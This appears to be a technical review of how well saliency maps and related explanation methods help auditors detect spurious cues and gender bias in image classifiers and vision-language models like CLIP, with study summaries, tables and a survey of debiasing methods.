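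The researchers attribute this to maps showing only where the evidence is, which helps little when two species look so alike. They measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. That correlation rests on only three tasks, so it is suggestive at best. In the third task, telling apart the leaves of two plant families, plain gradients were among the best methods, although they had not significantly helped with the huskies. An auditor therefore can't assume that the most useful map for one task will be the most useful for another. Fel, a co-lead author, later concluded in a doctoral thesis that saliency maps are good enough to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

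Saliency maps probably help people find the bias less in the doctor and nurse example than in the snow example, but more than in the fox example. Anyone can see that a map marks a face, but it marks a face for both classes, so the marked region alone doesn't show how the classifier tells them apart.

### Models with a planted tag, stripe or blur

In the husky experiments, the cue was plainly visible. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know which cue to look for and may never see it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. To train each biased model, they added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a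 blurred background. For example, the tag marked hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

Before computing any maps, they checked that each model really relied on its cue. They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the marked class $j$, added the cue, and counted how many predictions changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

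If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older children makes the model assign 90 of them to the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as biased if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same kind of edit to make a classifier label a sports car as a horse, but here it is applied to a whole set of images. The study is stronger than most because its evidence that a model relies on a cue doesn't come from the maps being tested.

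They then compared pairs of maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. There were three main measures:

- The known-cue measure compares the biased model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the biased model's map with a normal model's map for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because an auditor who doesn't know the cue would see nothing unusual.
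- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for an image containing the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks biased. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

These are the values for the tag in two of the three tasks:

| Task and method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
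| Bone age, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Bone age, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

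The first column shows that the maps mark a tag the model relies on, though less clearly on the knee X-rays, where every method except Guided Backpropagation scored about 0.5. The last column shows that the maps also mark a tag the model ignores, as they did with the balanced watermark. With plain gradients on dogs, the normal models' maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the biased models' maps were (0.71). An auditor who suspected the tag and looked for it in the maps would have wrongly concluded that a normal model relied on it.

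Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag, but their figures support this less well. All the methods except Guided Backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42 on the cause-for-concern measure across the three tasks, which is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The biased models' maps therefore looked different from the normal models' maps, even on images without the tag. That difference may be of no use to an auditor, since two normal models from separate training runs can also produce different maps. The published table has no figure for two normal models, so it doesn't show whether the bias caused the difference.

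With the blurred background, the maps failed even when the researchers knew the cue and included it in the image. The known-cue measure ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks. (An appendix gives much higher figures for blur in the bone-age models, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a different label. If they measure the same thing, the result for blur is less certain.)

### Why a cue escapes notice

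A saliency map can mark a tag only if the tag is in the image. To find the tag, an auditor therefore has to inspect an image that contains it, compute the map for the class associated with it, and recognise that the marked region is irrelevant. Otherwise, the auditor has to notice something odd in the maps of images without the tag and guess the cause.

A random sample can easily contain no examples of a rare cue. If 2% of the photographs contain the cue, an auditor who inspects 50 at random has a 36% chance of never seeing it. An auditor who suspects the cue can select photographs that show it, or add it by editing.

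Background blur is hard to identify from a saliency map because it has no outline and covers the whole background, so even a correct map would just mark the area around the subject. A viewer could conclude that the model uses the furniture or the colour of the wall. Methods that favour sharp edges may also barely highlight a blurred area. A similar cue could easily arise in an occupation classifier, for example if most photographs of doctors were professional portraits with a soft background and most photographs of nurses were snapshots from a ward.

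Software that proposes cues doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, a method that cuts images into pieces and treats the pieces as possible concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people would reject a biased model. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and gave the other group no warning.

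Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores from TCAV (which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names), the most influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
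| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group conclusively rejected the biased models. With a warning, only the TCAV users did, with a median of 2. The warning did not change the median for people who saw SmoothGrad maps.

The maps helped a little. Their users gave the biased models a median rating of 3, one point lower than they gave the normal models and one point lower than the biased models got from people who saw only predictions. But a 3 is neutral, and an auditor who is neutral about a biased model lets it through. The influential training images lowered confidence in the normal models too, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

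TCAV had an advantage in this test because its score comes with the name of the concept. A participant who has heard about tags and sees a high score for "tag" hardly needs to interpret anything. The study didn't include Grad-CAM, which had worked best for the huskies, so the result for SmoothGrad may not hold for all saliency maps.

### When a second classifier reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret. They found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the SSIM known-cue measure, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the values must depend heavily on how researchers prepare the maps.

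Cardozo and colleagues replace the human reader with a classifier that looks at a map and predicts whether the model behind it is biased. They trained 100 biased and 100 normal models for each planted cue. The maps from 70 models of each kind served to train the reader, and those from the remaining 30 to test it. In theory, the reader's average error $\ell$, measured in bits, estimates how much the two kinds of map differ:

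$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}$$

Here $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if biased and normal models produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The approximation needs a nearly perfect reader, which the researchers rarely had, so they report the reader's accuracy instead. An accuracy of 50% means the reader found nothing useful.

They used Integrated Gradients on two collections of simple computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in a room). The columns headed "unmarked" include only images that lack the cue and come from classes it never accompanied.

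| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unmarked | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The reader could recognise a biased model from saliency maps of images that lacked the cue, sometimes without error. The researchers acknowledge that these maps show no obvious sign of a problem to a person.

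This result shows that a cue can leave traces in maps of unrelated images, but not that maps reveal unknown cues to an auditor, despite the paper's subtitle. The reader learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as biased or normal, and the biased ones all had the same cue as the models in the test. Building such a training set requires knowing the cue already. The biased and normal models had also learned from different images, so the reader may have detected a side effect of the altered data rather than reliance on the cue. In the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues, networks that had never seen a watermark produced different maps from networks that had seen it and learned to ignore it. A better test would train the reader on some cues and test it on others.

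### Clinicians with a biased assistant

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who came from 13 US states according to The Hospitalist. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They also saw a reasonably accurate model's predictions in three cases and a deliberately biased model's predictions in another three. A biased model might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps on the chest X-rays as well, and 231 to see the predictions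 without heatmaps.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant.

Some of the biased model's heatmaps marked areas of low bone density, which is common in old age. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap marked bone rather than lungs, connect low bone density with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Clinicians know enough to do this, but they were asked to diagnose a patient, not to audit the model. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether trained auditors would find the bias, and much better evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect people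 who use a biased model.

Heatmaps may also add little to a good model's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

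### Reports in words

A description in words might help people who struggle to tell what a heatmap refers to. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class and captions 50 of them with a vision–language model, which then turns the captions into a report on the classifier's likely biases. The method needs no training data.

The researchers tested it on two classifiers that separate faces aged 20 to 29 from faces aged 50 to 59. The first learned from equal numbers of men and women in each age group. For the second, they over-represented men in one age group and women in the other. A hundred workers on Mechanical Turk rated the reports from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity and ease of interpretation. Reports on the biased classifier averaged 4.20 and 4.10 for the two age groups, and reports on the balanced classifier averaged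 3.89 and 3.88.

These ratings don't show that the reports help people find bias, because the researchers had told the raters about the biases in the data. The raters were judging how well a report described something they already knew. A direct test would give some people reports and others heatmaps, then ask both groups to pick out the biased classifier without being told which one it was.

### What separates success from failure

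How visible the cue is matters most. People spotted the snow, which was large, easy to name and clearly irrelevant to the species. Maps did not help them when the cue was the details of a fox's face, and helped clinicians little when it was bone density. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps themselves failed to show it.

Prior suspicion helps, but less directly than the 2022 study suggests. Nobody told participants in the husky experiments about the snow, but they saw photographs in which the correlation did not hold and the model was wrong. These errors may have made them suspicious, as a warning would. In contrast, warning people with SmoothGrad maps about spurious cues did not change their median rating. Suspicion is probably most useful before the maps are made, when the auditor is choosing which images to inspect and which class to explain.

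None of these experiments was designed to test whether people judge a biased model better when they also see a balanced model's maps, so the case for a baseline rests mainly on the measurements of false alarms. The closest evidence comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who showed people two text classifiers side by side, with the most influential words highlighted. The worse classifier scored higher on the ordinary test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Most people still chose the better one. But they could read the cue directly from the highlighted words, which isn't possible with a highlighted patch of an image.

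An audit of a doctor-nurse classifier meets the first condition, because faces and hair are visible in nearly every photograph. Viewers may miss this bias more easily than the snow, however, because heat on a person's face looks natural, whereas heat on the background of an animal photograph looks wrong at once. The auditor can make the problem easier to see by mixing correct and incorrect predictions from all four subgroups. The auditor can then ask viewers to predict the classifier's answers for new photographs, as Colin and colleagues did, to test whether they have understood that it labels women as nurses.

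## Occupation recognition in CLIP and other vision-language models

The original doctor–nurse classifier had only two classes and was trained on a few hundred photographs. A vision-language model doesn't need training for this specific task. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures gathered from the internet, and anyone can use it to sort doctors from nurses by typing two phrases.

### From a phrase to a saliency map

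CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers, the vector $f(x)$, and a text encoder turns a phrase $t$ into a vector $g(t)$ of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions, while those of mismatched pairs do not. Cosine similarity measures the agreement:

$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

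To classify an occupation, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and CLIP chooses the prompt most similar to the image. The similarities usually differ very little, but CLIP multiplies them by a constant, about 100 in the released models, before converting them into probabilities. Similarities of 0.27 for "nurse" and 0.25 for "doctor" therefore become probabilities of 88% and 12%.

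To compute a Grad-CAM map, an auditor uses $s(x,t)$ in place of the class score, so the target class is whatever the prompt describes. This makes a single map hard to read, because "a photo of a nurse" also describes a photo of a person, and heat on a face could come from that shared meaning. As with an ordinary classifier, the auditor can map the difference between the two scores instead:

$$s(x,t_{\text{nurse}}) - s(x,t_{\text{doctor}}) = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|} \cdot \left(\frac{g(t_{\text{nurse}})}{\|g(t_{\text{nurse}})\|} - \frac{g(t_{\text{doctor}})}{\|g(t_{\text{doctor}})\|}\right)$$

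Anything the two prompts share cancels inside the brackets. But if the training captions linked nurses with women, the remaining difference includes gender, and the map may highlight whatever in the photograph suggests a woman. The map can't show whether the link comes from the text encoder or the image encoder.

### Maps of people in CLIP

Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, collected 1,260 photographs by searching for "man" and "woman" in the languages of nine world regions. They used Grad-CAM to study positive and negative labels, and the maps they print are for the question "Who is the terrorist?" In a picture of two women from West Asia and North Africa, the map was hotter over the one wearing a hijab. This is a plausible sign of a harmful association, but it rests on a few examples. The question presupposes that someone in the picture is a terrorist,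 and any map that isn't blank has a hottest region. A map for a neutral question, such as "Who is the woman?", would show whether the hijab is highlighted anyway. The researchers also write that Grad-CAM showed that women from some regions were more likely to receive the label. Grad-CAM can't show this, because it explains a label that the user has already chosen.

For occupations, Mandal and colleagues compared image-text similarities but made no saliency maps. In the photographs from West Asia and North Africa, images of women had an average similarity of 0.200 with five female-dominated occupations and 0.186 with five male-dominated ones. For images of men, the figures were 0.180 and 0.192. Gaps of this size, once multiplied by 100, are large enough to change a label.

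Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, averaged heatmaps over standardised photographs from a psychology database. The database has 28 photographs of each of ten white women, posed from the waist up in either a black shirt or a black bra. The average is meaningful because the fixed framing keeps the face and chest in roughly the same place. According to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), the heat moved from the face to the chest when the women were partially clothed, with prompts that named an emotion.

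The comparison is well designed because the same women appear in both conditions. But a black bra against skin also creates prominent edges that a plain shirt doesn't, and these could account for some of the saliency. A test without saliency maps provides stronger evidence. Wolfe and colleagues measured how much more closely each photograph matched prompts that named an emotion than prompts that didn't, then compared the fully and partially clothed photographs. For anger, this difference was significantly larger for the fully clothed photographs in seven of nine models, with effect sizes above 0.8 standard deviations. In a similar test on search results for male and female doctors, seven of the nine models associated the women's photographs more strongly with sexual descriptions, relative to descriptions of the profession, than the men's.

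Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, argue that patterns across a whole dataset are hard to see in saliency maps of single images. They tested a way to describe a classifier in words, which fits the classifier to CLIP's image vectors and then approximates its weights by a weighted sum of word vectors. When they blurred one class of chest X-rays, the word "blurred" received more weight. When they instead raised the share of male patients in one class, the weights for "male" and "female" did not change to match. The method can therefore miss gender bias, which audits of occupation classifiers look for.

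### Testing faces without maps

Cropped faces contain hardly any evidence of occupation, so they offer a simple way to test whether a model associates occupations with gender. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces balanced by race. They ranked the faces by similarity to prompts for 33 healthcare jobs and examined the top 100 for each. Across four CLIP-type models, men made up only 1–10% of the top faces for "nurse" and 88–95% for "ambulance driver". For other jobs, the share of men depended on the model. For "dermatologist", it was 78% in one of OpenAI's models and 24% in another.

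Rankings like these exaggerate small differences. Suppose women's similarity scores for "nurse" average half a standard deviation above men's, and both follow a normal distribution. In a balanced collection of 100,000 faces, about 85% of the top 100 would be women, although the two groups overlap heavily. The ranking is good evidence that an association exists, but an auditor who wants to know how often CLIP mislabels people has to count the incorrect labels it assigns.

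Covering the face tests whether a network's association between occupation and gender survives without it. In *Biased Attention*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) fine-tuned four convolutional networks and four vision transformers to recognise chief executives, engineers, nurses and teachers. In the biased training set, 90% of the people in each class had the stereotypical gender. They measured how much closer each network's features for an occupation were to photographs of men than of women, and added up the absolute differences. Blacking out the faces lowered this total from 0.97 to 0.74 for the transformers trained on the biased set, which suggests that most of the association came from other cues. For convolutional networks trained on balanced data, the total rose from 0.21 to 0.79, so the measure is either noisy or sensitive to the black boxes.

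Mandal and colleagues also conclude that transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks do. Training on the biased set lowered the transformers' accuracy by 17 points, compared with 11 for the convolutional networks. However, the researchers retrained every layer of the transformers but only the last blocks of the convolutional networks, which could explain the difference.

### The audit of 25,416 FACET photographs

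FACET is a benchmark of photographs annotated with each person's occupation, perceived gender and perceived age group. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* reports an audit of CLIP ViT-L-14 on 25,416 of these photographs, covering 42 occupations. The audited model was trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of captioned web images. Only 55 photographs showed people labelled non-binary, too few to test separately.

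The model chose the right occupation 64.3% of the time, and its labels differed significantly by gender in 19 of the 42 occupations. The table gives the results for the two medical ones.

| People in the photographs | Labelled doctor | Labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Female doctors | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Male nurses | 20.1% | 44.9% |
| Female nurses | 3.1% | 83.1% |

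The model labelled even male doctors as nurses slightly more often than as doctors, so part of the problem is a general preference for "nurse". The further 38.8-point gap between female and male doctors comes from gender or something correlated with it.

To find where this happens inside the network, the researchers used the fact that a transformer's final image vector is a sum. Each of the network's 24 layers contains 16 attention heads, units that each collect information from the image's patches differently, and each of the 384 heads adds its own vector to the sum. Like the full image vector, these vectors can be compared with text. For each head and occupation, the researchers averaged the head's vector over all photographs of that occupation, then compared the average with the text vectors for the occupation ("doctor", "physician") and for gender ("woman", "masculine face"). They treated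 a head as suspect if it matched one demographic description clearly better than the others and also had some connection with the occupation.

They then replaced each suspect head's output with its average over all the photographs, a procedure called mean ablation. The head still contributes its usual amount but no longer responds to the individual picture. They measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which for two genders is

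$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs, and $\chi^2$ grows as the label counts for men and women diverge from those expected if label and gender were unrelated. $V$ ranges from 0, when label and gender are unrelated, to 1, when they are perfectly associated.

| | Accuracy | Cramér's $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four suspect heads averaged | 64.72% | 0.362 |
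| Four random heads averaged (ten trials) | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

Overall, the effect was small, with $V$ falling by only 5% and accuracy rising by 0.42 points, or about 107 more correct labels. The effect on doctors was large. Their $V$ fell from 0.399 to 0.212, the share of female doctors labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, and the share labelled as nurses fell from 78.2% to 55.3%. One head in the last layer produced most of this change. Accuracy on nurses dropped by 5.4 points, so the intervention moved some of the error from doctors to nurses.

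The overall $V$ of 0.381 is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, it is an average over the occupations with significant differences, but that can't be right because only nurses and doctors scored above 0.3. The figure probably comes from one table that pools all the photographs. It would then include the imbalance in who holds each job in FACET, and even a perfect classifier would score above zero. The occupation-level figures are a better measure of the bias.

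Disabling any four heads might have blurred the differences between groups, so the researchers also tested random sets of heads from the same layers as the suspect heads. Disabling the random sets left $V$ almost unchanged, while disabling the suspect heads lowered it by more than nine times the random sets' standard deviation. The comparison still favours the suspect heads somewhat. To choose them, the researchers tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that gave the lowest $V$ without reducing accuracy, using the same photographs on which they report the result. They did not select the random sets this way. This difference probably inflated the reduction a little but is unlikely to explain all of it, and repeating the test on new photographs would settle the question. The gain in accuracy is less certain, since it is only about two standard deviations above the random average.

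The same search found no effective heads for age. Averaging the three suspected heads lowered $V$ for age only from 0.224 to 0.222 and slightly widened the gap between younger and older guards.

### Attention heads and image regions

The ablation shows that the last-layer head affects the labels of female doctors across the whole dataset, which is evidence of reliance that no heatmap provides. But it doesn't show what the head responds to in the photographs, which could be faces, hair, clothing or the setting. A saliency map shows where in a photograph the evidence lies. The audit reports no saliency maps for individual heads, but an auditor could combine the two methods to make them. Each head's vector is a sum over the patches of the image, so comparing each patch's share with the text vector for "woman" would give a map for that head.

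Some of the gap between male and female doctors could come from what surrounds them in the photographs. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to guess the gender of people in FACET from only a list of the objects in each photograph. It was right 70.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. A second classifier, given the photographs with the person blacked out, was right 62.1% of the time. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed a gender-bias score for another version of CLIP ViT-L/14 by 18%, while a slight change in lighting changed it by 1%.

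Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting every bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes. They calculate the sensitivity as a percentage of the original score, so a trivial change in the score can make a model with little bias look unstable. An auditor should report the absolute change too.

### Edited portraits in chat models

A multimodal chat model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, tested six open models with edited images. They generated 500 faces, made about 50 versions of each with one feature changed, and asked the models to choose between pairs of words such as "competent" and "incompetent". They did not ask about occupations. Each model answered every question 12 times, with the options in different orders, and the researchers recorded the share $\phi$ of favourable answers. The effect of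 an edit is

$$\Delta = \phi(\text{edited image}) - \phi(\text{original image})$$

Clothing had the largest effects, and make-up raised the share of favourable answers by about 0.04 on average. Changes in hair length and colour had almost no effect on average, but long hair lowered the share by 0.021 for men and raised it by 0.006 for women.

The clothing result has a flaw that Kolli and colleagues acknowledge. The original portraits show only the head and shoulders, while the clothing versions show the whole body, so $\Delta$ mixes the effect of the clothes with that of the new framing. The researchers also report that age amplifies the effect of clothes. Comparing two outfits, both shown at full length, removes the framing:

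| Clothing | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | +0.085 | +0.126 | +0.163 |
| Casual | +0.021 | +0.054 | +0.097 |
| Professional minus casual | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.066 |

The advantage of professional over casual clothes is nearly the same at every age, so most of the apparent amplification seems to come from something all the full-length pictures share. Occupation audits should therefore use the same framing for every photographed or generated version, including the baseline.

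### Faceless figures

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, reversed the question and asked what gender a model infers from an occupation. They generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing people whose faces were hidden or missing, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. Asked to describe the picture, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. Asked to guess "male" or "female", they gave these shares of "male" answers:

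| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Make-up artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Stereotypes alone would not explain why the models labeled hairdressers male, so the models seem to default to "male" for all but a few occupations. The image generator could have contributed by drawing male builds under the uniforms, but results on real photographs of construction workers and nurses were similar.

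The researchers also made a different kind of heatmap by comparing the model's internal activations for each image patch with a list of male and female terms and finding the 20 closest. A patch with 14 female and 6 male terms scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The map was nearly blank for a kitchen without people, and it correctly marked a man and a woman who appeared together. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal.

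Such a map shows what a patch encodes, but the model's answer may not depend on it. For babysitters and hairdressers, the middle layers leaned female while the model answered "male". Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore also intervened on the model. Removing the gender direction from the middle layers lowered the share of "female" answers. Adding a female direction could turn "male" into "female", while a random direction did not.

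### Stated reasons

A chat model's explanation can fail to support its answer, so it is not a reliable substitute for a saliency map. In one example from the faceless figures, a model guessed "male" after noting that flower shops are "typically associated with women" and that a florist's job is not gender-specific, neither of which supports the guess.

Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, asked five open models to choose an occupation for 420 FairFace crops, with and without giving a reason. One model gave smiling as a reason for labelling a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. The researchers infer that the reasons are often rationalisations, and that the models respond to cues they don't mention. This is likely, but the two photographs differed in more than gender. A better test would be to edit one smiling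 face to look male and then female. If the occupation changed but the stated reason was still "smiling", smiling could not explain the change.

Desai and colleagues also report that asking for reasons reduced the number of "criminal" labels from 8 to 5. With about 2,100 answers in each condition, a difference of three could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes the models fairer.

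A model's stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. If a model's stated reason for answering "doctor" is a stethoscope, the auditor can repeat the question with the stethoscope removed from the image, then with the stethoscope restored and the face changed.

### Auditing without the data or the gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues could count the men and women in their training images and add more images of the underrepresented gender. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the original CLIP, because its exact training data are not public, as Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) note in *Multimodal Bias*. Researchers can search open collections such as LAION-400M for imbalances, but balancing occupations by gender would mean labelling people in hundreds of millions of pictures and retraining the model.

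The prompt is a new source of error. In the search for biased attention heads, the text representing "nurse" included "healthcare worker", which describes a doctor equally well. Replacing "nurse" with "healthcare worker" changes what the map is explaining, and may change both the regions it highlights and the predicted label. The auditor should write several prompts for each occupation before looking at any maps, use the same set for every photograph, and report how much the results vary between prompts.

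All the methods for heads, patches and gradients can be used on an open model. A closed model available only through a company's service doesn't expose gradients, so Grad-CAM can't be used. Occlusion needs a score for each class, which many chat services don't provide because they return only text.

Edited images are then the main test. The auditor can show two versions of a photo of a person in uniform, one with a man's face and one with a woman's, and ask "doctor or nurse?" with the options in both orders, repeating each question to measure the share of answers naming each occupation. With twelve answers per image, as in *StylisticBias*, the auditor can detect only large effects on one face, because a single changed answer moves the share by 0.083. Over 500 faces, the standard error of the average shift would be about 0.01 or less if the answers were independent, which is small enough to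 detect an effect of 0.03. These chat-model studies tested small open models, so an auditor of a large closed model has to repeat the test on that model.

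## Debiasing the classifier and auditing it again

Selvaraju and colleagues rebalanced their training photographs, but developers who can't collect new ones have to change the existing images, the training procedure or the network. An auditor then has to check whether the debiased model still relies on the cue and whether it has started relying on another one.

### Hiding the suspect region

The most direct correction is to cover the suspect region in the training images or add noise to it. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens tested this in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution* on networks that predict perceived gender from CelebA faces. They trained on 3,000 women, 2,000 of them blond, and 3,000 men, none blond, so every blond person in the training set was a woman.

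To decide what to hide, they trained a second network to recognise blond hair from one small patch of a photograph at a time. The patches where it was most confident contain the most information about hair colour, and any network could use them. A saliency map would be less suitable here because it marks only the regions that one particular network used, and a retrained network may use other regions.

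The table gives accuracy on test photographs balanced for gender and hair colour. For the second row, the researchers greyed out the most informative 40% of each training photograph.

| Training data | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 60% | 88% | 28 points |
| Biased, with regions greyed out | 69% | 80% | 11 points |
| Nearly balanced | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

Almost half of the narrowing came from worse results for women. Overall accuracy rose by one point, compared with nine points for the nearly balanced data. De Coninck and colleagues report 16 such comparisons, covering four attributes and four ways of hiding them, and accuracy for women fell in 15. For each comparison, they report only the amount of hiding that gave the strongest result, so the benefit on new data would probably be smaller.

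### Penalising saliency

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare five corrections and describe several others. One of the others, a 2017 method called Right for the Right Reasons, leaves the images alone and penalises the network for high saliency in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. A simple penalty of this kind is

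$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_p M_p \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $y$ is the class score and $x_p$ is the value of pixel $p$. The mask $M_p$ is 1 on the face and hair and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 at a face pixel and 0.1 at a coat pixel, and $\lambda$ is 2. The face pixel adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the loss and the coat pixel adds nothing. Halving the face gradient would cut its penalty to 0.125, so training lowers that gradient until lowering it further would raise the classification loss by more than it reduces the penalty.

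The penalty falls by the same amount whether the network switches to the coat or to a necklace outside the mask. The penalty also works only for cues with a definite location, which rules out skin tone or a blurred background.

### Changing the features or the weight of each group

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) avoids the need for a location by penalising a direction in the network's internal features. It first finds a concept vector $v$ for the cue, much as TCAV does, and then trains the network further with the loss

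$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a$ stands for one layer's activations and $f(a)$ for the output computed from them. The term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the direction instead of penalising it. If $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue, it replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)$$

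Every image then has the same value along $v$, so later layers can't use that value to distinguish images. If the directions for long hair and for a nurse's tunic overlap, the projection also removes some of the information about the tunic.

Other corrections change how much each subgroup counts during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight to subgroups on which the network currently has a high loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every subgroup. It assumes the network has already learned to detect coats and stethoscopes but gives them too little weight.

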